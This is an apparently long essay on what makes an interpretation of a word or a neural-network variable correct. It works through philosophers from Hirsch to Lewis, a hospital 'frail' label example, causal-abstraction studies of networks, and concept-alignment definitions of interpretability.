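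One of Hirsch's examples is a short poem by Wordsworth about a dead girl whom the earth now carries round "with rocks, and stones, and trees". Cleanth Brooks read the ending as a lover's shock at her lifelessness. F. W. Bateson found it consoling, because she had become part of the life of nature. The words fit both readings. Hirsch thought Bateson's was more probable because Wordsworth at that time tended to see rocks and trees as alive. That judgement could change with new evidence about the poet but not with a reader's preference.

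Hans-Georg Gadamer argued in *Truth and Method* (1960) that a text's meaning always goes beyond what its author had in mind. Readers bring expectations from their own place in history and can't set them aside to read as the author's contemporaries did. For Gadamer, understanding brings the text's outlook together with the reader's, which he called a fusion of horizons. He compared this to the work of a judge, who has to decide what an old statute requires in the case at hand. Gadamer regarded that decision as part of understanding the statute.

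Hirsch objected that Gadamer left no stable standard for telling a correct reading from an incorrect one. If the reader's situation helps to make the meaning, Brooks and Bateson might have understood two different poems. Gadamer did allow that readers go wrong if they find that their expectations don't fit the text but hold on to them anyway. But that test can't be used to choose between Brooks and Bateson if both readings fit the poem.

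Suppose the developers chose the word "frail" in 2015 with the Fried phenotype in mind, and the hospital adopted the Rockwood index in 2022. For Hirsch, the label still means what the developers meant, and a clinician who reads it by the new definition misreads it, though its significance for treatment may have changed. For Gadamer, the clinician has to make sense of the label for the patient in front of her, and the developers' intention doesn't settle what it means. She can still go wrong if she ignores parts of the display that conflict with her reading. But if she wants to know how well the developers tested the label, she should ask what they meant by it, as Hirsch would, because any evidence they had in 2015 concerned Fried's definition.

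Hirsch later moved somewhat closer to Gadamer's view. In a 1984 article, he accepted that applying a text to new cases can be part of its meaning if the author meant the words to cover more than the cases they knew. The developers certainly meant "frail" to apply to patients the hospital had not yet admitted. It is less clear that they meant it to follow later changes in the definition.

### The person whose action needs explaining

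The sociologist Max Weber used "subjectively intended meaning" for the meaning an action has for the person who performs it. In Ciatto's framework, subjective meaning belongs instead to the person who interprets something. In Weber's example, an observer sees at once that a man is chopping wood, but to explain why, the observer has to find out whether the man is earning a wage, stocking up on firewood or working off his anger.

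Weber said he was not looking for an objectively correct meaning, of the sort a lawyer might seek in a statute. An observer can be wrong about what the woodcutter intends, and so can the woodcutter, because people often act half-consciously and the motives they admit to may conceal others. Weber therefore treated even a convincing account of someone's motives as a hypothesis that observers had to check against what people do.

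Weber's question applies to the hospital nurses who ticked the "frail" box. They may have been marking patients whom the ambulance crew had asked them to watch, rather than assessing frailty. An analyst who read the ticks as diagnoses would then misunderstand what the nurses were doing. The nurses themselves might underestimate how much a patient's arrival by ambulance influenced them.

Alfred Schutz, who developed Weber's ideas, pointed out that even calling the man's movements "chopping wood" already interprets them. His postulate of adequacy requires social scientists to describe an action so that anyone who acted that way, and the people around them, would understand the description in everyday terms. "Nurses tick the box when an ambulance crew tells them to keep an eye on someone" meets this requirement, but "Ticks load on the third component of the admissions data" doesn't until someone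 explains the component in terms of what the nurses do, however well it predicts the ticks.

Schutz's requirement concerns a typical actor, so one nurse who rejects the account doesn't refute it. A nurse's agreement doesn't prove it either, since people can accept a false but flattering account of their motives. The analyst's account can be wrong because it makes no sense as a description of nurses' work, or because it makes sense but is untrue.

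The requirement doesn't apply directly to the network's variable, because the variable isn't a person acting for reasons. If the nurses find the developers' account of the variable perfectly intelligible, that shows only how the nurses understand the account.

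## What could make one reading correct and another mistaken?

If the nurses, the clinicians and the daughter can all be wrong about "frail", there must be a fact about what it means. How people use the word and how the variable behaves can rule out some readings, but several may fit equally well. Some philosophers argue that several would still fit equally well even if we had all possible evidence. Researchers have found a similar problem in small neural networks, where they can count the readings that fit.

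### Plus and quus

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), Kripke imagines someone who has never added a number as large as 57. When she works out 68 + 57, she gets 125. A sceptic tells her that she used to mean something else by "plus", a function he calls quus:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x \text{ and } y \text{ are both below } 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

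If he is right, she has to answer 5 to go on using the word as she always has. She can't refute him with her earlier sums, because they fit both functions. For example, both give 110 for 55 and 55.

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) explains, the sceptic grants her complete knowledge of her past behaviour and state of mind, and asks which of those facts made "plus" mean plus. She might reply that she learned a procedure, such as pushing two heaps of marbles together and counting the result. The sceptic says that by "count" she meant "quount", which is the same as counting unless one of the heaps had 57 or more marbles, in which case the answer is 5. He can reinterpret any rule she cites in the same way. Kripke also considers mental images, distinctive feelings and the grasp of a Fregean sense, and finds that none of them rules out quus.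 According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Rule-Following and Intentionality*, Kripke was presenting Wittgenstein's argument as it struck him, without endorsing it.

The clinicians could face a less fanciful version of the quus problem. Suppose the Fried phenotype and the Rockwood index had agreed about every patient the hospital admitted before the 83-year-old. The staff's past use of "frail" would then fit both definitions, so it wouldn't show which one the word meant when the definitions disagreed about this patient.

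Kripke sets two conditions for a reply to the sceptic. It must pick out plus rather than quus, and so settle which answers are correct even for sums nobody has done. It must also show why she *should* answer 125, not just that she will. Philosophers disagree about how much the second condition demands, and some deny that meaning by itself determines what anyone ought to do.

### Rabbits and rabbit parts

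In *Word and Object* (1960), Quine imagines a linguist among people whose language no outsider has translated. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past, and the linguist writes down "rabbit". But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit, so pointing can't show which one the word means. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but only after translating the local expression for "is the same as". If he translates it as "belongs to the same rabbit as", "gavagai" can still mean "rabbit part".

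Quine concluded that translation is indeterminate. Two translation manuals could each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say and still conflict, and nothing would make one right and the other wrong. Noam Chomsky objected that this is the normal situation in science, where theories always go beyond the data. Quine replied that rival theories in physics differ over a further fact, even if we can't find it out, whereas two conflicting manuals could both fit every physical fact. The difference matters for neural networks too, since several readings of a network may survive only because nobody has run the right test.

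### Reinterpreting every word at once

Putnam later found a way to change what every word in a language refers to without changing which sentences are true. For example, suppose a language can describe only a patient called Vera, a nurse called Omar, and Bed 4. A permutation $\pi$ takes Vera to Omar, Omar to Bed 4, and Bed 4 to Vera. We apply it to everything the words stand for.

| Expression | Ordinary reading | Permuted reading |
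|---|---|---|
| "Vera" | Vera | Omar |
| "Omar" | Omar | Bed 4 |
| "Bed 4" | Bed 4 | Vera |
| "is frail" | true of Vera only | true of Omar only |
| "examined" | holds from Omar to Vera | holds from Bed 4 to Omar |

"Vera is frail" is true on both readings. On the permuted reading, "Vera" stands for Omar, and "is frail" is true of him. "Omar examined Vera" is also true on both, while "Vera examined Omar" is false on both. This works for any names $a$ and $b$ and any relation $R$, because if $I$ is the ordinary reading, then

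$$\langle I(a), I(b)\rangle \in I(R) \iff \langle \pi(I(a)), \pi(I(b))\rangle \in \pi(I(R)).$$

Three things can be permuted in six ways, one of which changes nothing, so the ordinary reading has five rivals. With ten things, it has 3,628,799. An explainee who correctly marks every sentence about the ward as true or false has shown that she knows which sentences are true, but each permuted reading predicts the same marks.

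Putnam also showed how to preserve the truth of sentences in every possible situation. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* describes a version in which "cat" applies to things that might just be cherries. Putnam didn't believe our words are so indeterminate. He thought the absurd result refuted metaphysical realism, the view that how the world is doesn't depend on our best theory of it.

### Matching a network to almost any algorithm

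Researchers in mechanistic interpretability often claim that a network implements a simpler algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines how informative such claims are. One of its tasks is to decide, given four items, whether the first two match if and only if the last two match. An obvious algorithm checks each pair separately and then compares the results.

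Researchers test whether a network works this way by swapping part of its activity between two inputs. For example, in the input (3, 3, 5, 8), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the algorithm's answer is no. In a second input, (1, 4, 7, 7), the first pair doesn't match. If we carry that result over to the first input, neither pair counts as matching, and the algorithm's answer changes to yes. Researchers make the corresponding swap inside the network and check whether its answer changes too. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of swaps after which the network gives the same answer as the algorithm.

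A swap needs an alignment map, which identifies the part of the network's activity that corresponds to "the first pair match". Most researchers allow only linear maps, which in practice rotate the axes along which they measure the activity. The general theory, causal abstraction, doesn't require maps to be linear. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly if any reversible map is allowed. The possible inputs must be countable, each input must produce distinct activity at every layer, and every layer must be able to produce every output. The algorithm's steps must also fit the order of the network's layers, and the network must solve the task.

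Roughly, an unrestricted map can act as a codebook. It can identify the input from a pattern of activity, look up the algorithm's output for that input, and return another pattern that makes the network produce that output. The researcher then credits the network with computation done by the map.

The experiments went further than the theorem by including networks that couldn't do the task. Sutter and colleagues reached over 80% accuracy with their most complex map on a small three-layer network with random, untrained weights. They also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, on completing sentences such as "Mia and Leo went to the shop, and Leo gave the bag to" with the right name. Only the models with 160 million parameters or more learned to do this, yet an algorithm for the task matched untrained models of every size almost perfectly.

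Some matches failed. On the task with pairs, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm that begins by copying the first item, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to a map with too little capacity. More importantly, the map for sentences about people had low accuracy on names it had not seen in training. It matched the algorithm on familiar names but diverged from it on new ones, as quus diverges from plus. A further test exposed this difference, whereas Kripke's sceptic can always move the point of divergence beyond the last test.

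### Forty-five thousand explanations of one network

*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies networks small enough to search almost exhaustively for explanations. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simple logic gates can compute XOR in several ways. A network might compute "A or B" and "A and B", and answer yes if the first is true and the second is false. Or it might compute "A without B" and "B without A", and answer yes if either is true.

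They first looked for circuits, parts of the network that compute XOR correctly when everything else is removed, and found 85. Then they looked for ways to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logic gates. A neuron can have more than one interpretation. Suppose its activity is 0.1 when both inputs are false, 0.5 when one is true and 0.9 when both are. If we count anything above 0.3 as "on", the neuron computes "or", but if we count only activity above 0.7, it computes "and". On average, each circuit had 535.8 interpretations consistent with the rest of its activity, for a total of 45,543 across all the circuits.

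Méloux and colleagues took two algorithms for XOR and looked for places in the network that matched the algorithms' steps. They found 159 matches with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, including some for each algorithm. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once, up to about four, reduced the number of explanations, but many remained.

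These networks are tiny, and Méloux and colleagues can't say how many explanations a large language model would have. But they found 3,209 working circuits in the last layers of a bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't solve the problem, because using one extra neuron is a poor reason to reject a completely different explanation.

They also consider a pragmatic reply, that it doesn't matter which explanation we choose if all of them let us predict and control the network. That is fair for some purposes, and the surviving explanations agree about a good deal. On all of them, the network's output depends on whether the two inputs differ. But they don't agree on whether a particular neuron stands for "or", so the reply doesn't help someone who wants to know that.

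### What a speaker would say

The simplest answer to Kripke is that the woman means plus because she is disposed to give sums. If we had asked her for 68 + 57 last year, she would have said 125. But she isn't disposed to add numbers so long that she would die before she finished reading them, and the sceptic can redefine quus so that it differs from plus only for those numbers. She may also be disposed to make mistakes. If she often forgets to carry, her dispositions fit a function other than plus, and her mistakes in addition count as correct values of that function.

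Defenders of dispositions reply that we should consider what the woman would say under better conditions, with more time and attention. Kripke answers that nobody knows what a person with an unlimited memory would say, and that defining better conditions as those in which she answers correctly already assumes what she meant. Simon Blackburn offered the stronger defence that a finite thing can have a disposition that covers unlimited cases. A glass is fragile, for example, even though someone could strike it at endless places and times. People are also disposed to check their answers and withdraw mistakes. This helps to exclude quus, but it still describes what she would do and doesn't tell us what she should do.

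The XOR network shows that finite dispositions aren't the whole problem. Without noise, it has only four possible inputs, and we know its output for each, so we know its outward dispositions completely. We still can't choose between the explanations, because all 85 circuits give the same four outputs. Adding facts about how the network responds to internal changes isn't enough either, because all 159 matches passed a test of that kind.

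### Agreement and obligation

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* describes a sceptical solution that does not require a fact about the individual to make "plus" mean plus. On this view, people may say that someone means addition by "plus" if her answers agree with theirs often enough. If a shop assistant adds 68 and 57 and charges 5, the other people in the shop will correct him, and if he keeps doing it, they will stop saying that he means addition.

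Wright (1984) objects that if meaning is supposed to be objective, a whole community is no better off than a single speaker. In Kripke's example, the sums that everyone has ever done are finite too, and also fit some version of quus. A defender can reply that the solution is meant to explain when people are entitled to correct each other, not to make the whole community right. Wright allows that something like this may support a thinner notion of correctness. That is enough for the clinicians to correct the daughter, but researchers who all call the variable F17 "poor nutrition" could still be wrong about it.

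Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) bases correctness on obligations instead of agreement. People who assert something commit themselves to what follows from it, and others may ask what entitles them to say it. On his account, the meaning of a sentence depends on these commitments and entitlements. Suppose again that the Fried and Rockwood definitions have given the same result for every patient so far. A clinician who uses Fried has to withdraw "frail" if the patient turns out to have only two of the five signs, but a clinician who uses Rockwood doesn't. The two clinicians therefore mean different things by "frail" even before they disagree about a patient.

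Inferences between sentences can't exclude Putnam's permuted readings, because those readings leave every valid argument valid. Brandom's account of meaning also includes what people may say when they see something and what they ought to do as a result. The harder objection is that people have taken only finitely many attitudes to each other's commitments, just as they have done only finitely many sums. If the obligations consist in what people are disposed to criticise, they will fit some version of quus as well as they fit plus. Brandom anticipated this objection and answered that criticism can itself be correct or incorrect. He didn't try to explain obligations in terms of anything more basic, so his account will satisfy only readers who think Kripke's sceptic was wrong to demand such an explanation.

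In either case, the theory applies better to words than to a network's variables. The developers, not the variable, take on a commitment when they put "frail" on a screen.

### What evolution or training selected

Ruth Millikan looked for the standard in biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but animals have hearts because earlier hearts pumped blood. A heart that can't pump is therefore defective, even if most hearts in a hospital ward have the same defect. In *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984), Millikan applied this idea to meaning and argued that a signal can be wrong when it fails to do what selection favoured it for.

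In a later paper, she answered Kripke with the example of hoverflies. A male chases a passing female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. His ancestors' chases fit a simple rule, but they also fit rules that differ from it only for angles at which no female has ever passed. Only the simple rule explains why his ancestors caught their mates, because the extra clauses in the other rules never affected a chase. The fly's turning mechanism is therefore for following the simple rule, and a fly that turns the wrong way has malfunctioned. Kripke wanted an account of what someone should do, and malfunction provides a modest version of that "should" without implying that flies have duties.

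Jerry Fodor objected that selection can't distinguish properties that always occurred together. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, which in their ponds were nearly always insects, so the signal in the frog's brain might mean "insect" or only "small, dark, moving thing". Millikan replied that the signal's meaning depends on the systems that use it. The frog's stomach needed food, so in her view the signal means food. Karen Neander, who also explained meaning through function, looked at what the detector responds to and concluded that the signal stands for something small, dark and moving.

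Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) extends functions to include those a system acquires through learning. Roughly, a state represents whatever correlation explains how the system achieves the results that learning rewarded. In the hospital, training rewarded agreement with the nurses' ticks, which went mostly to patients who came by ambulance. If the variable responds to arrival by ambulance, then arrival explains its success much better than frailty does. The developers wanted the variable to do something else, which gives it a second function, so when we call it defective we have to say which function we mean.

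This approach deals well with Sutter and colleagues' untrained models. Nothing has selected their weights for any task, so they have no functions, and an alignment map that fits them perfectly is no evidence of what they represent. A drawback is that a network whose random weights happened to equal those of a trained one would represent nothing either, much as Davidson's imaginary Swampman, a chance duplicate of a man, would have no thoughts. A defender can accept this, because a stone that happens to be shaped like a tin opener isn't a faulty tin opener, however badly it opens tins.

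The approach is less decisive about the trained XOR network. Training rewarded correct answers, whichever circuit produced them. Two circuits might both have the function of computing XOR, just as both kidneys have the function of filtering blood. Some of the rival explanations might then be true together. But the training history doesn't obviously determine whether we should read a neuron as "or" or as "and".

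### Natural properties

Lewis thought that the world itself makes some readings better than others. In *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984), he argued that things and classes are more eligible for our words to refer to if their boundaries follow real similarities and differences. The green things are more eligible than the "grue" things, which are green until some date and blue afterwards. In a whole hospital, the permuted reading of "frail" would apply to a jumble of nurses, beds and drip stands with nothing in common, so it would be less eligible than the ordinary reading. Plus would be more eligible than quus for a similar reason.

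Putnam replied to all such proposals that saying words refer to natural classes, or to whatever causes us to use them, only adds a sentence to our theory. A permutation can reinterpret "natural" and "causes" along with everything else, and the new sentence will still be true. Lewis answered that this confuses the constraint with the sentence that describes it. The constraint requires a correct reading to assign natural classes to the words, not to make the sentence "words refer to natural classes" true. This answer seems right, although, as Lewis noted, it won't defeat a challenger who keeps asking what fixes the reference of the words we use to state the constraint.

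Kripke had considered a similar idea, that plus is the simpler hypothesis, and rejected it. Simplicity may help us choose between two hypotheses about a fact, but the sceptic denies that there is a fact. Lewis can reply that he treats naturalness as part of what makes people mean what they do, not as evidence of what they mean.

Other considerations can outweigh naturalness. Lewis weighed the eligibility of a reading against how much of what we say it makes true. He described an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and pointed out that he had just referred to it. "Frail" could therefore mean something slightly unnatural if that fits people's use of the word much better. Naturalness also gives us no reason to prefer Fried or Rockwood unless one of them comes closer to a real condition.

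For networks, the restriction to linear maps plays a role similar to naturalness in Lewis's account, and some definitions of concept alignment also require simplicity. With linear maps, the algorithm matched the largest Pythia model better as the model learned the task, whereas with a complex map it matched almost perfectly from the start. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them towards linear maps, but they can't formally justify the choice, and other researchers have found that networks store some information non-linearly. Nobody yet knows what the natural divisions inside a network are, though we have some idea which classes of animals or metals are natural.

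### Chalmers's thought logs

Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, uses theories of this kind to interpret AI systems. He argues that we need to know which propositions a system represents, not just which concepts are active in it. If the concepts of killing and of humans are active, the system may be representing that it should kill humans or that it shouldn't. We also need to know whether it treats a proposition as a goal, a belief or a supposition. His long-term aim is a "thought log" that would record a system's most important attitudes as they occur. For the hospital, an entry might be "judges with probability 0.8 that this patient will be readmitted".

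The project descends from Lewis, who asked in 1974 how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means if we knew all the physical facts about him. For an AI system, Chalmers starts from its structure, weights, activity, inputs, outputs and history, plus any relevant facts about its environment. To get from these facts to a thought log, we would need a theory of what gives internal states their content, and philosophers have many partial theories but no complete one.

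Chalmers observes that most of these theories rely on information or use. If content depends on information, a state represents what it correlates with under suitable conditions, such as those of evolution or training. If content depends on use, a state represents whatever its effects are directed at. Information works well for perception but less well for abstract ideas such as democracy. Use works better for those, but often leaves several contents possible. He reports that theories increasingly combine the two.

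The best evidence about a network also combines information and use. Researchers trained a network on the board game Othello and found activity that correlated with whether the piece on a given square was black or white, which is evidence of information. When they changed the activity from "black" to "white", the network made moves that suited a white piece, which is evidence of use. In another study, a feature of the language model Claude responded to text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, and amplifying the feature made Claude talk about the bridge constantly. But other bridges could also activate the feature, so its content may be less specific than its label.

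We could investigate the hospital's variable in the same way. To test what information it carries, we would compare its values for robust patients who came by ambulance and frail patients who walked in. To test how the system uses it, we would raise the variable artificially and look at the system's other predictions. If the system then predicted a slow recovery from surgery and a higher risk of falls, the effects would fit a representation of frailty. If only its estimate of when the patient was admitted changed, the effects would fit arrival by ambulance better.

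The two tests could give different results. The variable might respond to ambulances but affect the rest of the system the way a measure of frailty should. A theory that gives more weight to use would imply that the variable represents frailty and is often wrong, while one that gives more weight to information would imply that it represents arrival by ambulance and is nearly always right. Chalmers doesn't settle how to weigh them, but he expects work on AI to improve the theories, because researchers can inspect and alter a network far more thoroughly than they can Karl.

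Externalism is another complication, because two identical networks in different surroundings might represent different things. Chalmers suggests including the surroundings in the evidence or, where we don't know them, keeping to content that depends only on the system's internal states. For many purposes, we could then replace "water" with a description such as "the clear liquid around here".

### Right about the word, right about the variable

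*What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, an introduction to representation for AI researchers, distinguishes a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is the activity inside the network, and the content is the property outside the network that it tracks and uses. The hospital's explanation involves two vehicles, the word on the screen and the variable behind it. Each has its own content, so someone can be right about what one represents and wrong about the other.

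Suppose the screen now displays the Fried definition under the word "frail", so that nobody can dispute which definition applies. Of 100 patients, 50 came by ambulance, 30 are frail, and 20 are both. The variable responds only to whether a patient came by ambulance, so the screen labels all 50 ambulance patients frail. A clinician who trusts the label expects it to pick out the 30 frail patients. A porter who has noticed which patients get the label ignores the definition and assumes that "frail" is hospital jargon for "came by ambulance". We ask each to sort the 100 patients twice.

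| | Correct about which patients are frail, as the screen defines it | Correct about which patients the screen will call frail |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician | 100 | 60 |
| Porter | 60 | 100 |

The clinician understands the sentence "this patient is frail" but is wrong about the system, while the porter misunderstands the sentence but could tell you what the variable tracks. The clinician is right about the word because of the definition on the screen and the medical practice behind it, so the community's corrections and Brandom's commitments are relevant there. The porter is right about the variable because of how it behaves and perhaps how training shaped it, which we discover by experiment.

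Neither the clinician nor the porter can tell that the screen's explanation is false for 30 of the 50 patients it calls frail. The clinician knows what would make the sentence true but expects it to appear only beside frail patients, while the porter knows where it will appear but thinks it is true every time. To find the error, someone has to know both what "frail" means and what the variable responds to. The developers could then correct it by changing the label to "came by ambulance" or by retraining the network until the variable responds to frailty.

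## How can interpretability be defined relative to a particular explainee?

The hospital's developers can change the label or retrain the network to try to make a word match a variable, but a variable that fits the clinician's concept of frailty may not fit the daughter's. *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) therefore defines interpretability as a machine's ability to communicate with one specific person. For example, an explanation for a doctor may need the word "intraepithelial", which most patients would not understand.

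### The name-transfer game

Marconato and colleagues distinguish three sets of variables. The factors $G$ are the facts about the world that produce an observation, such as a photograph or a medical record. The human concepts $H$ are the properties a particular person recognises in the observation and has names for. The machine variables $M$ are the properties the model has learned to represent.

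Neither the person nor the machine has to recover the factors that generated the data. Most people know nothing about the biological processes that make an apple look ripe, yet they can see that it is red. A colour-blind person may have no concept for a difference in wavelength that affected a photograph.

Suppose the person names the machine's variables using a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the variables. She turns the knob for colour and watches the display. If she can work out which variable changes with the knob, she calls it "colour".

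Suppose a clinician played this game with the hospital's variable, which responds only to arrival by ambulance. If she turned the knob for frailty without changing how the patient arrived, the variable wouldn't change. Comparing the variable with a list of frail patients would be less informative. She would find a correlation, because in the earlier example of 100 patients, 40% of those who came by ambulance were frail, compared with only 20% of the others. In practice, though, it is hard to collect or construct records that differ only in frailty.

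Concept alignment is the relation between $H$ and $M$ that lets the game succeed. For each machine variable $M_j$ that an explanation uses, it requires that

$$M_j = \mu_j(H_{\pi(j)}, N_j),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the matching human concept, $N_j$ is independent random noise and $\mu_j$ is a function that satisfies two conditions:

- **D1:** $M_j$ depends on only one human concept. While that concept stays fixed, changing the others has no effect on $M_j$.
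- **D2:** Averaged over the noise, $M_j$ either always rises or always falls as the concept increases.

Every concept in question must also have at least one machine variable. It may have several.

### Celsius, Fahrenheit and a scrambled thermometer

Marconato and colleagues give the example of a model that represents a piece of metal with three variables: its temperature in Celsius, its temperature in Fahrenheit and its colour. Heating the metal raises the Celsius variable from 20 to 700 and the Fahrenheit variable from 68 to 1,292. Both depend only on temperature and rise with it, so both can be called "temperature".

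The colour variable changes too, because hot metal glows. This doesn't violate D1, since the heat affects that variable only by changing the metal's colour. Someone who knows that heat changes colour would expect this change, and would be suspicious of a "temperature" variable that had no such effect. If someone paints the metal instead, only the colour variable changes.

A representation is disentangled if each of its variables responds to only one factor, and many researchers have treated this as a sign of interpretability. Marconato and colleagues prove that disentanglement is equivalent to D1, so it doesn't guarantee D2. Suppose a variable encodes body temperatures of 36, 37, 38, 39 and 40 °C as 3, 1, 5, 2 and 4. It depends only on temperature, but a nurse who watched it as the temperature rose would see it jump about and couldn't guess its next value. A variable that recorded $|T - 37|$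 would also be disentangled, but it would have the same value at 36 and 38 °C, so she couldn't work out the temperature from it.

D2 excludes both variables, although the second exclusion may be too strict. A nurse could easily learn to read $|T - 37|$ as "distance from normal", even if she couldn't call it "temperature".

D2 is rather permissive in another way. It accepts both Celsius and Fahrenheit, though a reading of 39 is a fever in Celsius and close to freezing in Fahrenheit. It even accepts a variable that falls as temperature rises. Alignment therefore ensures that a name fits a variable, but not that the explainee knows which values are high. The two people who read the heatmap's red in opposite ways could both be looking at an aligned variable. Marconato and colleagues allow a stricter version of D2 where an application needs one.

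D1 also rules out *concept leakage*, in which a variable meant for one concept carries information about another. The journal version, *Interpretability Is in the Mind of the Beholder*, describes a learned concept of "red" that also responds to a few blue objects. If the model classifies a blue object as positive because of this response, the explanation will be that the object is red. Leakage can occur even if developers supply labels for every concept they want the model to learn.

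### Two explainees with different concepts

Suppose a model stores the grip strength of a patient's right hand, $x$, and left hand, $y$, in kilograms. Explainee A, a hand therapist, thinks about each hand separately, so her concepts are $x$ and $y$. Explainee B treats strokes and thinks about total strength, $s = x + y$, and the difference between the hands, $d = x - y$. We assume B has no separate concept of either hand's grip. B still has as much information as A, because $x = (s + d)/2$ and $y = (s - d)/2$.

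The machine variables $M = (x, y)$ are aligned for A. We can check whether they are aligned for B by having B turn her two knobs for a patient with a grip of 20 kg in the right hand and 16 kg in the left.

| | Total $s$ | Difference $d$ | $M_1$ | $M_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 36 | 4 | 20 | 16 |
| B raises the total | 40 | 4 | 22 | 18 |
| B raises the difference | 36 | 8 | 22 | 14 |

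$M_1$ rises from 20 to 22 whichever knob B turns, so she can't name it after either concept, and D1 fails for her. The developers could use $M = (s, d)$ instead, but then D1 would fail for A.

Perhaps a cleverer variable could suit both. It would have to be a function $f$ of one of A's concepts and also a function $g$ of one of B's. If those concepts are $x$ and $x + y$, we need

$$f(x) = g(x + y) \quad \text{for all } x \text{ and } y.$$

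Setting $x = 0$ gives $g(y) = f(0)$ for every $y$, so $g$ is constant, and $f$ must be too. The same argument works for the other three pairs of concepts. A constant variable fails D2 because it neither rises nor falls. Adding noise doesn't avoid this result, since we can apply the argument to the variable's average.

The idea fails even though grip strength can't be negative or unlimited. If each hand can have any strength from 0 to 50 kg, setting $x = 0$ makes $g$ constant from 0 to 50, and setting $x = 50$ makes it constant from 50 to 100.

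The two explainees know the same facts about every patient, and neither has misunderstood anything, yet no single variable can have a name for both of them. The model could compute all four quantities and show each explainee her own pair, but then A and B would receive different explanations.

### Naming variables in blocks

Marconato and colleagues also offer a looser definition, *block-wise alignment*, which sorts the human's concepts and the machine's variables into blocks. Each machine block may depend on only one human block, but the variables within a block can mix. A machine can therefore store an object's position as an angle and a distance while the person thinks of left and right, up and down. In place of D2, the map between the blocks must be reversible on average, and the explainee must be able to simulate it by anticipating how the machine's variables will change.

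B's total and difference can form one block, and $M_1$ and $M_2$ another. Converting between them means taking half a sum and half a difference, which B can probably do in her head. A and B can then both call the machine's block "grip strength", and they will agree on what it means to say that grip strength raised a patient's risk, though they still won't share a name for $M_1$.

If the model stored $x^2 - y^2$ and $2xy$ instead, our patient's values would be 144 and 640. These two numbers determine the grip of both hands, so the map is reversible, but few doctors could work back to 20 and 16. A mathematician might recognise 144 + 640*i* as the square of the complex number 20 + 16*i* and take the square root. Marconato and colleagues mention this family of maps, called conformal maps, as an example of a reversible relation that people may find hard to simulate.

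The looser definition depends heavily on what the explainee can simulate. If we put all of her concepts in one block, D1 no longer excludes any mixing among them, and only her ability to follow the map limits what counts as aligned. Without that limit, the definition would be nearly as permissive as the unrestricted maps that Sutter and colleagues used to match algorithms to untrained networks. Marconato and colleagues add that the concepts in a block should belong together, unlike "nose shape" and "sky colour". They propose user studies to find out what people can simulate, and accept that a person's knowledge and cognitive limits make it hard to agree on one definition. An experiment with B would tell us little about what the daughter can simulate.

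### Understandable by definition

In this framework, the target meaning is the explainee's own concept, and a machine variable counts as interpretable if it matches that concept. Marconato and colleagues write that the human's concepts "are understandable by definition", and the journal version adds "to the human they belong to". They therefore define a match without considering whether the human's concept is apt.

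Burge's patient thinks he has arthritis in his thigh, so a variable that tracks inflammation of the joints is aligned with his doctor's concept of arthritis but not with his. To align the variable with his concept, the developers would have to make it respond to his thigh as well, and he would never find out that he was using the word wrongly. Likewise, if someone thought "frail" meant "short of money", a variable that tracked income would align perfectly with their concept.

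The formula also allows us to fill $H$ with the concepts of people other than the reader. The target is a public meaning if we use the concepts of the doctors who apply the Fried phenotype, and the intended meaning if we use the developers' concepts. The definition becomes audience-relative only when we fill $H$ with the concepts of whoever is reading.

Developers make this choice, often without noticing, when they collect labels to train or test a model. Marconato and colleagues point out that crowd workers are impractical for tasks that need expertise, such as medical diagnosis, and that labels from online sources or language models may combine several people's meanings. They suggest training on general labels first, then adjusting the model with a small number of labels from the explainee. The number needed depends on how well the model is already aligned. Matching ten yes-or-no concepts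 to ten machine variables could take up to $2^{10}$, or 1,024, labelled examples if the variables mix the concepts together, but only about ten if each variable already follows one concept.

They also say that communication can fail despite perfect alignment, for instance because the reader is distracted, and can succeed without it. Small differences in meaning may be harmless, and only the concepts and values that appear in the explanations need to align. For example, a model that explains which apples are ripe has to mean the same thing by "red" as the explainee does, but not by "blue".

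Alignment is also separate from faithfulness to the model. Developers sometimes train an additional program to detect concepts in a network's activity, without changing the network itself. That program could match the clinician's concept of frailty perfectly even if the network did not use frailty.

A person's concepts can be inadequate because they leave something out. *Concept frustration* (Parisini, Soelistyo et al., 2026) looks for such gaps by comparing concepts that people have labelled with the representations that a large model learned without those labels. Ordinary geometric measures of similarity missed the conflicts between the two, but measures adapted to the task detected them in both language and vision. A doctor could use this method to discover that her list of concepts lacks one that the task needs, but Burge's patient couldn't use it to discover that he has misapplied a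 concept he already has.

### "Red" in the model and "red" for the human

In *Position*, Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) argue that most definitions of interpretability are too informal to guide model design. They propose four *symmetries*, properties that should still hold after a transformation such as translation into the user's terms.

| Symmetry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Inference equivariance | The user can predict the model's outputs by reasoning in her own terms |
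| Information invariance | The model keeps the information that the task needs and discards the rest |
| Concept-closure invariance | "Red" in the model matches "red" for the human |
| Structural invariance | The model has a form that the user can reason about, such as a linear one |

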